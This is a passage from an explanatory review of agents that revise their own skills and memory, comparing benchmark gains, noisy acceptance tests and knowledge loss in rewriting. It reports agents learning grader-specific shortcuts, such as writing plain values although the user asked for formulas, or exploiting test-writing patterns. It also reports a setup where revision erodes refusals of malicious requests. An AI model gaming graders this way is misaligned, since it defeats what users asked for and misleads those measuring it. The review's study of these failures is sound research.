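| Voyager | Programs that work, after correcting errors | The game | Code library, by adding | Must work once |
| ExpeL | Both | Task result | One list of rules | Votes |
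| ReasoningBank | Both | The agent's own base model | Store of lessons, by adding | None |
| ACE | Both | Reference labels | One playbook | Counters and removal of duplicates |
| EvoSkill | Failures | Reference answers | Skill folders, including scripts | Validation score |
| SkillOpt | Both | Benchmark's grader | One skill document | Strictly higher validation score |
| SkillsVote | Successful subtasks | A model, using any available test results | Skill library | Review of the evidence, without a new run |
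| SkillOS | Both | The agent system itself in use; task success in training | Skill library, including deletion | None in use |

### What three designs would keep from one failed spreadsheet

Suppose a user asks an agent to fill a column with prices by looking up each product in another sheet, and mentions XLOOKUP. The agent works out that the price table's headings are in row 4, below a title and some blank cells, and uses a Python library to write a correct formula in every row. But the library doesn't calculate formulas, so the saved cells have no values until someone opens the file in Excel. The grader finds no values and marks the task as failed.

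With ReasoningBank, the agent chooses what to store based on its own verdict, because it never sees the grader's. If the model notices the missing values, it might write a lesson called "Check saved results", which says to reopen the file and confirm that every cell has a value. If it sees correct formulas and labels the run a success, it might store the strategy "Use lookup formulas to match records across sheets". Either lesson would go straight into memory, and the agent could retrieve it the next time someone asks for a lookup.

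SkillOpt's optimizer would read this failure alongside others and store nothing from it alone. If several of the failures had empty cells, the optimizer could propose a rule to calculate the answers in Python and write them as plain values. SkillOpt would keep the rule only if it raised the score on other spreadsheet tasks. Yang and colleagues' agent learned this rule, one of several changes in a run that raised the share of test tasks solved from 40.4% to 78.9%.

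SkillsVote would separate finding the headings from filling in the prices. If evidence showed that the agent had found the right row, SkillsVote could add an instruction to the library to look for headings below titles and blank cells. The failed step would remain in the diagnostic record. SkillsVote would add a rule about plain values only after an agent had tried that approach and succeeded.

SkillOpt's rule is the most useful of these for passing the benchmark, but it might not produce what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a formula may expect the sheet to update when a price changes, and plain values don't update. The rule applies even when the request mentions formulas, because the grader checks only the values in the cells. The validation tasks use the same kind of grader, so they can't reveal this problem.

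### Does it matter which evidence the agent sees?

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, compared the kinds of evidence used to revise skills while keeping everything else the same. For each of 14 usable combinations of three base models and five benchmarks, they ran the same revision procedure three times from the same starting skill, showing the optimizer only successes in one run, only failures in another and both in the third. They then selected the best skill by validation score.

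A revised skill won in 11 of the 14 combinations. Nine of these skills came from runs that used both successes and failures, two from runs that used only failures, and none from runs that used only successes. The difference in test scores was largest on spreadsheets.

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | 50.2% | 42.0% | 39.9% |
| Successes only | 47.7% | 50.2% | 39.1% |
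| Failures only | 85.8% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Both | 82.2% | 79.7% | 68.7% |

A likely reason is that an agent that always writes formulas succeeds mainly on tasks where formulas do no harm, so its successes contain no hint of the missing rule. The pattern didn't hold for Gemini on a set of advanced mathematics questions, where successes alone led to a higher test score than failures alone (61.3% against 56.6%). The experiment also used whole runs, so it doesn't test SkillsVote's method of finding successful steps within a failed run.

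These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose agents gained more on new tasks when they could also learn from successes. But those agents had to work out what had gone wrong, whereas Liu, Su and colleagues' optimizer was told which runs had failed, and its revisions had to pass validation. Failures are probably most useful when something outside the agent identifies them and a test can filter out wrong lessons.

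How a system handles failures also affects whether it benefits from them. Ouyang and colleagues found that adding failures to ReasoningBank raised its success rate on a set of online shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. The same change lowered the rate for Agent Workflow Memory, a system designed to store successful routines, from 44.4% to 42.2%.

### Which differences matter for safety?

Writing directly to memory is the riskiest choice in the table, because an unsafe lesson can affect the next task. In ReasoningBank, the lesson also stays in memory, because the harness never removes anything. SkillOS can delete a bad skill, but only if the curator recognises it as bad. The curator's reward has no term for safety and favours short libraries, so keeping a warning that doesn't help complete tasks may even lower the reward.

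The danger grows when the same model does the work, judges it and writes the lesson. A model that wrongly believes a formula is enough will probably make the same mistake when it grades the result. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's judge agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time, so about one run in four produced lessons based on the wrong label. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found similar success rates between 70% and 90%, which suggests the system tolerates a fair amount of error. But they flipped labels at random, whereas a real judge's mistakes are more likely to cluster on the tasks the model misunderstands, where they would reinforce one another. The experiment also didn't measure harm, only task success.

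Using one model both to perform tasks and to revise the skill is less worrying if something else scores the results. In some of Yang and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 did both, but the benchmark's own grader determined whether a revision stayed, so the model could still write a bad rule but couldn't approve it. Where no such grader exists, a direct comparison can help. Designer-RSI uses a model as judge but has it compare results with and without each change under matched conditions.

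Even an independent test catches only the problems it measures, so EvoSkill and SkillOpt could both accept an edit that helps an agent finish more tasks but makes it skip a confirmation step. The definition of failure can also create risks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) adapts EvoSkill to a test environment that includes malicious requests. In this setup, a malicious task counts as failed if the agent doesn't carry out the harm, so a refusal becomes a hard case for the proposer to fix.

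Systems also differ in how many tasks a bad edit can affect. ReasoningBank retrieves lessons from only one past task by default, so a bad lesson mostly affects similar requests. SkillOpt puts its whole document into every task, so a harmful rule could influence all of them, but a person could also find it much more easily.

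## Does a revising loop do better than fixed procedures?

A revising loop sometimes does much better than the procedure it started from. In many other settings the gain is small or absent, or making several attempts at each task would work about as well. The result also depends heavily on which fixed procedure the loop is compared with, since four generic instructions are easier to improve on than instructions written by an expert.

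### MemSkill's gain on long conversations

Zhang and colleagues compared MemSkill with cut-down versions of itself on LoCoMo, using a language model to score the answers from 0 to 100. They trained the system with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then gave what the training produced to a Qwen model without further training.

| Version | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.82 | 54.14 |
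| Random choice of skills | 48.43 | 42.84 |
| Designer may refine skills but not add any | 47.45 | 48.88 |
| Four original skills, never revised | 46.50 | 36.15 |

Revising the library added 7.3 points with Llama and 18.0 with Qwen. With Llama, refining the four original skills added only about one point, so nearly all the gain depended on new skills such as the one for recording dates. But with Qwen, refinement alone added 12.7 points.

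The test behind these numbers is small. The two held-out conversations contain about 300 usable questions, so the gain with Llama amounts to roughly 22 more correct answers. The answers also aren't independent, because all the questions about a conversation draw on the same memory bank, and one bad note can lead to several wrong answers. The score is also sensitive to settings unrelated to revision. When the system read 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 512, its score fell from 53.82 to 48.11, and at 2,048 tokens it rose to 50.46.

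Existing memory systems with fixed procedures are a harder comparison for MemSkill than its own four starting skills. With Llama, A-MEM scored 49.71 and MemoryOS scored 48.64, and MemSkill beat A-MEM by 4.1 points. MemSkill also needed only 215 model calls, compared with 1,548 for A-MEM, but that is because it reads longer stretches of text at once, which a fixed procedure could do too.

MemSkill's lead varied across other tests. On about 100 examples from LongMemEval, another conversation benchmark, the skill library it learned on LoCoMo scored 60.9, compared with 56.4 for the best competitor. In ALFWorld's simulated household, without worked examples in the prompt, MemSkill completed 57.7% of tasks, compared with 46.0% for the next best system. But on AppWorld, a benchmark of tool use, an agent with worked examples and no memory scored 46.4%, and adding MemSkill raised that only to 47.3%.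 With a much smaller Llama model, MemSkill's lead on LoCoMo shrank to 0.4 points.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing skills?

MemSkill both revises its skills and trains a controller to choose among them, so the full system's score doesn't show how much revision contributes. Zhang and colleagues also ran several comparisons with Llama in which a simpler method chose the skills.

| Library | What chooses the skills | Score |
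|---|---|---|
| Evolved | Trained controller | 53.82 |
| Evolved | Untrained similarity between embeddings | 50.80 |
| Evolved | Prompted language model | 48.73 |
| Evolved with a prompted model choosing throughout | Prompted language model | 46.34 |
| Hand-tuned and static | Prompted language model | 44.90 |

The full system beat the static, hand-tuned library by 8.9 points. Replacing the trained controller with a prompted model, while keeping the evolved library, cut that lead by 5.1 points, so more than half of the advantage came from trained selection. The remaining 3.8 points are the difference between the two libraries under the same kind of selector.

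The static library is also an odd stand-in for one written by a human. Zhang and colleagues started from MemSkill's own best library, had GPT-5.6 Sol Pro improve the instructions using ideas from other memory systems and feedback from the benchmark, and then checked the result by hand. The comparison shows that these changes made an evolved library worse, but it leaves open how well a library written from scratch by an expert would do.

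The score of 46.34 is the least favorable result for the loop. In that version, the designer kept revising skills from failures but there was no trained controller, and the system did no better than four fixed skills with a trained controller (46.50). In tests on LoCoMo, the controller picks seven skills by default, more than the fixed library contains, so it presumably passed all four to the executor every time. If so, the comparison nearly isolates the effect of revision, and revision alone did not improve the score.

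Trained selection can't help much when there are only four skills to choose from, so the two parts seem to depend on each other. That is a reason to be careful about crediting the whole gain to learning from failures.

### Forty-two runs of the same loop

The study that compared successes and failures as evidence, *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, also shows how often revision works. Liu and colleagues ran 42 loops, three for each of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Each loop lasted up to ten rounds. In each round, the agent attempted about 40 training tasks, the same model proposed up to four edits, and the edited skill replaced the current one unless it scored lower on validation. Only a higher score counted as a new best.

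Of the 388 candidate skills, 55 set a new best, or about one in seven. Most of these came early, with 38 among the 167 candidates in the first four rounds and 17 among the 221 after that. Yet six of the 11 revised skills that Liu and colleagues finally selected first appeared in rounds six to nine. Stopping after round four would have saved more than half of the work but missed those six skills.

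The late rounds of GPT-5.5's run on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with web snippets, look more like a search with many misses than like steady learning. The first revision raised the validation score from 80.0% to 81.0%. The next seven rounds mostly reworked rules about when to give a person's full name and when to give only the surname, and none of them raised the score further. In round nine the model added one clause requiring the agent to answer a question about a property with the value alone, and the score reached 82.0%.

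Of the 11 skills selected on validation, nine improved on the test tasks. The table gives the change in percentage points from the starting skill.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | +35.6 | +37.7 | +28.8 |
| LiveMath (questions on recent mathematics papers) | −6.6 | +22.6 | +10.4 |
| OfficeQA (questions on US Treasury documents) | +6.8 | Kept starting skill | Kept starting skill |
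| SearchQA (quiz questions) | +2.3 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| DocVQA (questions on page images) | Kept starting skill | +0.5 | Not tested |

All 11 of these skills drew on failures, but failures were not always necessary. In a wider check on SearchQA, the best skills for Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5-Plus came from successes alone and raised test scores by 3.8 and 2.9 points, respectively. The successful SearchQA answers shared a short, consistent form that the model could turn into a rule.

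The large gains on spreadsheets come mostly from the rule about writing plain values instead of formulas. In Gemini's run, the loop found this rule in the first round, and validation rose from 38.5% to 69.2%, about 70% of the run's total improvement. An engineer who knew how the grader worked could have put the same rule into the starting skill. The loop found it without being told, which is useful when nobody knows what is missing, but the gains are measured against a fixed procedure that had an obvious gap.

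GPT-5.5's revised skill added 53 points on new workbooks when the task was to change particular cells, but only 3 points when the task was to change whole sheets.

Other skills were similar. Those for SearchQA mostly concern how to phrase an answer. DeepSeek's skill for LiveMath includes the tip that the correct choice is often the option claiming that a stronger result can be proved, which reflects how people wrote the test and doesn't help with mathematics. GPT-5.5's skill for OfficeQA is a better example of a procedure that would be useful outside the benchmark. In the failures, the agent answered numerical questions without opening any documents, so the revised skill requires it to search and read before it calculates. On a panel of 57 questions that Liu and colleagues ran three times, this skill was ahead by 17.5 points on average.

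On LiveMath, GPT-5.5's revised skill passed validation, with 20 of 35 questions correct to the starting skill's 18, but scored lower on the test, 42.5% to 49.1%. Chance could account for the loss, since the starting skill scored only 43.4% and 40.6% when Liu and colleagues ran it again, and the revised skill was 6 points ahead on a repeated panel of 100 questions. DeepSeek's apparent gain, from 10.4% to 20.8%, is just as doubtful, because its unchanged skill scored 23.6% on a rerun. Gemini's gain of 22.6 points is harder to attribute to chance.

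### Would extra attempts do as well?

A revising loop runs the agent many times before it produces anything, and a user could instead use the same computation to attempt each task several times. Liu and colleagues tested this alternative with GPT-5.5 and the unrevised starting skill. In one version, the agent made independent attempts, and the task counted as solved if any of them was right. The result is an upper bound because it assumes that something can always pick out the right answer. In the other version, each attempt built on the one before, and only the last counted.

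| Benchmark | Starting skill, one attempt | Revised skill, one attempt | Starting skill, any of several attempts | Starting skill, last of several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 75.6% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| OfficeQA | 62.8% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 50.5% | 85.8% | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| LiveMath | 49.1% | 42.5% | 68.9% | 48.1% |

Independent attempts nearly matched the revised skill on SearchQA and equalled it on OfficeQA, but on spreadsheets they recovered only about 4 of the 35 points. An agent that believes a formula is enough will write formulas on every attempt, so trying again rarely helps without the missing rule. Extra attempts help when the agent already gets the task right some of the time. The LiveMath figure overstates their benefit, because the questions offer five options and eight independent random guesses would include the right answer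 about 83% of the time. Letting the agent reread its previous answer did little on any of the four benchmarks, because the agent can't tell from a wrong answer what the mistake was.

Even where the two approaches score the same, they use different numbers of model calls. GPT-5.5's winning run on SearchQA used 2,750 calls, after which each question needs one call. Making six attempts at each question takes five extra calls every time, so the skill uses fewer calls overall after about 550 questions, not counting the two losing runs. A company that answers the same kind of question thousands of times would soon pass that point, but someone with fifty questions would not.

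Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made a similar comparison for loops that revise the whole harness. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models and a budget of five attempts or five rounds of revision. Without access to the tasks' tests, the revised harness solved 67.4% of tasks on average, slightly below the 68.2% that the original harness solved in one attempt. Making five attempts and having the model select one gave 72.3%. With access to the tests, the revised harness solved 69.7% and the five attempts solved 82.0%. The comparison with tests favours the five attempts, because the tests identify a correct solution whenever at least one attempt produces it.

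Wang and colleagues also ran the loop on 45 of the tasks, chose a harness using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average gain was exactly zero. This is the more damaging result because the method is meant to produce something reusable.

Yet revision did clearly better in long games. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar visual games whose rules they have to discover, and scores them against human efficiency. Wang and colleagues let the agent revise its memory, skills and tools separately for each game, and compared this with repeated refinement under a fixed harness, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 with revision, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2. When the agents updated only their memory, they scored 59.3 and 25.9, so much of the gain came from skills and tools. The agents wrote small programs for jobs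 such as comparing successive frames.

These games suit a revising loop because the rules are new to the agent and it gets feedback throughout. Those two models also had plenty of room to improve. With Claude Opus 5.0, however, the harness that the experiment built on already scores perfectly on all 25 public games when its original memory updates are switched on, so further revision of skills and tools could not raise the score.

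### What experts write and what agents write

A fixed procedure can do much better than the plain starting skills in most of these experiments. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much expert-written skills help on 87 tasks from fields including science, finance and software. Each skill had to explain how to handle a class of problems without giving away the task's answer, and an ordinary program graded the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Pass rates rose most in natural science, by 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models already know more of the usual procedures in those last two fields.

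On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also asked the agent to write its own skills first and then work with only those. It scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. In some runs the agent never opened what it had written. In others, writing the skill displaced work on the task, or the skill contained mistakes written as if they were certain.

This is evidence against asking a model to write down what it already knows. It doesn't test a revising loop, because the agents had no failures to learn from and nothing checked the skills before use. But it fits the spreadsheet results. A skill helps when it corrects something the agent would otherwise get wrong, and the correction has to come from a source such as an expert or a graded failure.

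The average gain for experts is probably higher than most users would see. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and they supplied a small set of relevant skills with each task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all evidence on skills comes from tests like this, where someone has picked the right skill and the agent has no memory of earlier work. In practice, an agent chooses from whatever its user has installed. The benchmark sets out a design for comparing these two situations, with and without memory.

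Agents did worse with expert skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Typically, the skill prescribed a correct but cumbersome method without specifying when a simpler one would work, and the agent abandoned a better approach of its own or got stuck. Length may have made this worse. Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained about 20 points, while those with the most exhaustive documentation gained 0.7, though the tasks differed in other ways too. A revising loop has an advantage here because its acceptance test can reveal that a reasonable-looking skill isn't helping, whereas a fixed skill stays in place until a person notices the problem.

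### Lessons and records in automated research

The choice becomes less stark when people write the rules for what an agent keeps. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that run machine-learning experiments, read the scores and try again. Each agent made 100 attempts at each of ten data-science competitions and 50 at each of 50 programs that had to run fast on a graphics processor. After an attempt, it could write skills for later ones. The skill library started empty for every task, so the study shows how lessons help with further work on the same problem, but not whether they carry over to new ones.

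Keeping a skill library improved performance by only 2.1% over having none, partly because the library grew too large. On the competitions, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b finished with an average of 312 skills. Tam and colleagues added a rule that deletes any skill the agent hasn't picked for five attempts in a row, which left 31. Across all models and tasks, this rule improved results by a further 4.1%. Merging similar skills improved them by 2.2%, and turning proven skills into permanent instructions improved them by 3.0%. However, merging sometimes made it less clear when a lesson applied, and permanent instructions could remain after the solution they came from was no longer in use.

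A better record of past attempts helped more than any change to the skills. The ordinary harness showed the agent only the most recent attempts that would fit, about six on average. When the agent instead got a short digest of every attempt and could open any attempt in full, it could see 42 attempts in about two-thirds of the space, and results improved by 8.6%. A single running summary took up as little space as the digests but improved results by only 0.3%, apparently because it lost the details of individual experiments.

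The stronger models relied less on their lessons. GPT-6 Sol selected about one skill for every two attempts, while gpt-oss-120b selected six or seven per attempt. Managing the library improved GPT-6 Sol's results by 2.1% on average and gpt-oss-120b's by 5.1%. General lessons may add less new information as base models improve, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

The best harness in the study used a loop that wrote its own lessons within fixed rules about what to keep. People chose the deletion rule and the format of the digests, and neither changes with experience. With GPT-6 Sol, this harness won medals in 16 of 22 competitions, while two established research harnesses won 13 and 14 with the same model and number of attempts.

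### When fixed procedures are the better choice

If a task is stable and people already know how to do it, a revising loop has little to improve. GPT-5.5's starting skill for DocVQA scored 96.2% on validation, and none of the 23 candidate revisions beat it, even though the search took hundreds of runs. For such work, a short procedure that an expert has tested on a few examples is usually the better choice, with extra attempts at the occasional hard case if there is a way to tell which answer is right.

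Scarce feedback is a stronger reason to leave a procedure alone. In Wang and colleagues' experiment without tests, revising the harness lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, while choosing among five attempts raised it to 79.2%. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* that thirty rounds of rewriting without feedback lowered the scores of good expert skills by about 15 points on SkillsBench. A little feedback may not be enough either. GPT-5.5's LiveMath revision was accepted on a margin of two questions out of 35.

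Some users also need to know in advance what an agent will do, even if a less predictable one would score higher. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini revise the same LiveMath skill. GPT-5.5's final version has the agent return only the letter of the chosen option, while Gemini's has it return the option's full text. Both won on validation, but a program written to read a letter would fail on Gemini's. Staff at a bank or hospital may also have to show which instructions were in force on a given day, and the instructions need retesting after every accepted revision.

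Such an organisation can still use a loop to prepare a procedure, have people read it, and then freeze it, much as MemSkill stops changing its skills before deployment. This keeps whatever the loop discovered and avoids changes during use. But the frozen procedure goes out of date, and someone has to notice when the tasks have changed enough to run the loop again.

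## What happens when the check on a revision is noisy or missing?

A revising loop depends heavily on its acceptance test, because most proposed changes are poor. Only 55 of the 388 candidate skills that Liu and colleagues tested set a new best on validation. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found that after the first rewrite of a short instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites improved on the version they would replace. A loop can tolerate many bad proposals if it rejects them, since each one wastes only a test, but accepting one changes the procedure that later tasks and revisions start from.

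### How luck passes for improvement

Suppose an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks in the long run attempts 200 validation tasks. It won't score exactly 80%, because some sets of tasks are easier than others and because the agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points.

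Suppose the proposer writes ten revisions that don't affect performance. If each version were scored on its own set of 200 tasks, the errors would be independent and the ten scores would scatter around 80%. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 4.4 points, above the true value. The loop would keep that revision and log an improvement, though the agent's performance would be unchanged. About nine times in ten, at least one of the ten revisions would outscore the current version.

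Loops usually test every version on the same tasks, which shrinks the problem. If the 200 tasks are easy, they are easy for every version, so that part of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. Only tasks on which two versions get different results can separate them. If that is one task in ten, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.10 / 200), or 2.2 points. Half of that variance comes from each version, so each version's own error is √(0.05 / 200), or 1.6 points, and the best of ten looks about 2.4 points better instead of 4.4.

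The table shows how many points the best of several worthless revisions would appear to gain, on average.

| Revisions compared | Independent errors | Same tasks | Same tasks, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Running each version four times and averaging the results halves the remaining error but takes four times as much compute. Repeated runs can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, though. A revision may really help on these 200 tasks but on few others, and every rerun would still show the gain. Detecting this requires fresh tasks that weren't used to choose the revision. Once anyone uses their results to choose another revision, those tasks are no longer fresh.

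### How large the effect is in working loops

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting requests from bank customers and solving school math problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it outscored the current version on the same selection set used in every round. The researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out items. They committed to their hypotheses in writing before the main runs.

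With 16 items in the selection set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. But on question classification, even the loops with 16 items produced real gains of about 14 points, because they started from a single sentence that was easy to improve.

Results are worse when the starting instruction is already good, as it would be for an agent in regular use. In the four runs planned for this case, the reported gains for a newer Qwen model with 16 selection items were 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on bank requests. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and didn't change on the second.

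Using the same selection set in every round also affects later decisions. A version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and the next candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It may protect the loop from some bad revisions, but it may also make it reject good ones. Either way, the inflated score remains in the log.

Drawing new tasks for every round would remove that hidden bar, but harmful revisions could still pass. If a revision lowers true performance by 2.2 points and the comparison has a standard error of 2.2 points, the revision will still outscore the current version about 16% of the time. If most proposals are slightly harmful, the agent can get steadily worse even though each accepted revision scored higher than the version it replaced. In a test in one setting, fresh selection sets did not improve the final result.

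The remedy that needs the fewest evaluations leaves the loop unchanged and corrects only the gain it reports. They scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items normally uses, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as many of the gains people hope to detect. Measuring an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred items.

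### Are stricter tests the answer?

A revision can also raise the average score while breaking tasks that the previous skill solved. If it fixes 12 validation tasks and breaks 10 others, the score rises by two tasks and an ordinary test accepts it. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage in edits that passed SkillOpt's test. With a DeepSeek model, accepted edits broke 42.8% of the tasks that the previous skill had solved on OfficeQA and 36.5% on LiveMath, but only 4.8% on SearchQA.

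Some of these breakages are probably chance. An agent that solves a task half the time will sometimes fail it after an unrelated edit, and LiveMath scores moved by several points when Liu and colleagues reran an unchanged skill. The figures therefore mix real damage with ordinary unreliability, and neither is a good basis for a permanent change.

SAGE replaces the average with a count of wins w, the tasks that the revision newly solves, and losses ℓ, the tasks that it newly fails. It accepts a revision only if three conditions hold:

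- w − λℓ is above zero, where λ is at least 1, so that a loss can count for more than a win.
- The balance of wins and losses would be unlikely if the revision were no better than break-even.
- The share of previously solved tasks that the revision breaks stays under a set limit.

With λ = 1, the second condition depends on how often a fair coin would do at least as well. Twelve or more heads in 22 tosses happens 42% of the time, so 12 wins and 10 losses are very weak evidence. Eight wins and no losses would happen by chance only once in 256.

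This test raised SkillOpt's final score by an average of 8.7 points across four models and five benchmarks. On OfficeQA, LiveMath and SpreadsheetBench, it accepted no edits that broke solved tasks.

Hu and Tang got a different result with a similar paired test. It allowed a 5% chance of accepting a worthless revision, and it missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of real improvement on question classification with their two models. One likely reason is the size of the selection set. With 16 tasks, a revision needs at least five wins and no losses to pass, which is a measured gain of 31 points. A test that strict rejects most good revisions along with the lucky ones. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a revision on one half of the tasks and confirming it on the other half, but this did no better than the simple rule.

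Strict tests therefore seem worthwhile when there are enough validation tasks to detect a modest improvement. Even then, each test limits the chance of error only for a single comparison. A loop that tests 40 worthless edits, each with a 5% chance of passing, will accept two of them on average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't control errors over a whole run.

### Lessons that enter memory untested

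Neither ReasoningBank nor Agent Workflow Memory tests a lesson before storing it. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with a GPT-5-mini agent on three web-browsing benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). They ran each experiment three times. They told the model that writes the lessons whether each task had really succeeded, so any remaining problems couldn't come from an agent misjudging its own success.

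Results varied more from run to run with these methods than without them. The standard deviation was higher than for the same agent without memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, and more than 50% higher in 11 of them. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but there is a clear reason to expect more variation with memory, since a chance event early in a run can leave a lesson that affects later tasks.

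The average gains were small. ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it slightly. The original papers reported larger gains, but for weaker agents, which performed worse with memory than the new agent did without it.

Even the small gain depended on the order of the tasks. WebArena's usual order runs roughly from easy to hard. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's expected gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5. Agent Workflow Memory also did worse on shuffled tasks. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order. People don't send an assistant their easiest requests first, so the shuffled result is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

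Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons and found that many were based on a misunderstanding of the task or the environment. The prompt for writing lessons didn't mention that the agent could only use a browser, so the model kept recommending APIs that the agent couldn't access. One task was to find a product to relieve jaw grinding. The agent advised seeing a dentist, failed, and then stored a lesson about gathering patient details before giving medical guidance.

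The agent also learned a flawed method from tasks that succeeded. When a map site was slow to load, it estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. Roads are rarely that direct, but the estimate was sometimes close enough to pass. The method then went into memory as a success, and the earlier it was stored, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks. A task's success is therefore not enough to show that the lesson drawn from it is sound, and someone would have to try the lesson on other tasks to find out.

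As a remedy, the researchers gave the lesson-writing model the grading criteria and the browser's error messages, and changed its prompt to rule out strategies that the environment didn't support. This raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% on the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points on the second. The changes recovered 31% of the loss, but the agent still performed worse than it did with no memory.

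The remedy would also be harder to apply outside a benchmark because there are usually no grading criteria to consult. One of its instructions was to avoid lessons about asking a person for confirmation, because nobody was there to answer and the agent could wait until its time ran out. In ordinary use, such lessons would often be worth keeping.

### Rewriting with no feedback at all

Guo and colleagues had models revise skills without even a record of what the agent had done. They gave a model an expert-written skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and asked it to identify problems and improve the text. The model then kept revising its own latest version, for thirty rewrites in all, without attempting a task or receiving a score. Six models did this, and each then worked as an agent using the skills it had rewritten.

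This is more extreme than most real systems, but people do ask models to shorten or update skills without testing the result. By default, Nous Research's Hermes Agent edits its skills without testing the changes.

On the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, the average pass rate was 7.1 points below its starting level after the first rewrite, 10.9 below after the fifth and 14.6 below after the thirtieth, so about half of the total drop came from the first rewrite. One model did slightly better after its first rewrite, but by the thirtieth all six models were at least 10 points below where they had started. On LogicBench, which tests logic, models did no better with the rewritten skills than with no skill, and on MedCalc-Bench, which covers medical calculations, they did slightly worse.

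To find out what had gone missing, the researchers asked each model to write ten skills from the topic alone. They then split the expert skills into items such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and had another model check which items appeared in the ten new skills and which survived the rewriting. Averaged over the three benchmarks, 84.2% of the items that a model always wrote for itself survived thirty rounds, compared with only 23.1% of the items it never wrote.

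A model may remove a specific command or an unusual exception as clutter if it would not have generated that item itself. Unless a task fails because the item is missing, nothing in the process corrects the removal. On SkillsBench, only 6% of such items lost in the first rewrite were present again at the end, compared with 30% of the other lost items.

This pattern alone doesn't prove that the missing items caused the lower scores, since the rewrites may also have introduced mistakes. To test the cause, Guo and colleagues first removed weakened or altered versions of the lost items from the final skills, so that the text wouldn't contradict itself. They then restored the items that the model never wrote for itself, the other lost items, or both. The table gives average scores in per cent.

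| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Items the model never wrote restored | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| Other lost items restored | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| All lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items that the model never wrote recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as much as restoring the other items. Restoring all the items recovered only a little more. This is good evidence that losing the expert's less predictable knowledge caused much, but not all, of the decline.

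The two sets of restored items could differ in length, so a second experiment controlled for length. The researchers cut the original skills in two ways, each removing the same number of words, just under a quarter of the text on average. Deleting items that the model never wrote lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points across two models, while deleting other items raised it by 0.6 points.

Most of these figures come from one run per task, so luck could affect them too. To check this, Guo and colleagues ran the full set of tasks sixteen times with one model. The rewritten skills did worse than the originals in all sixteen comparisons, by 13.2 points on average. The drop was even larger when two models rewrote the policies for a simulated airline and shop in τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. With GPT-6.1 Sol, success fell from 72.6% to 18.9%.

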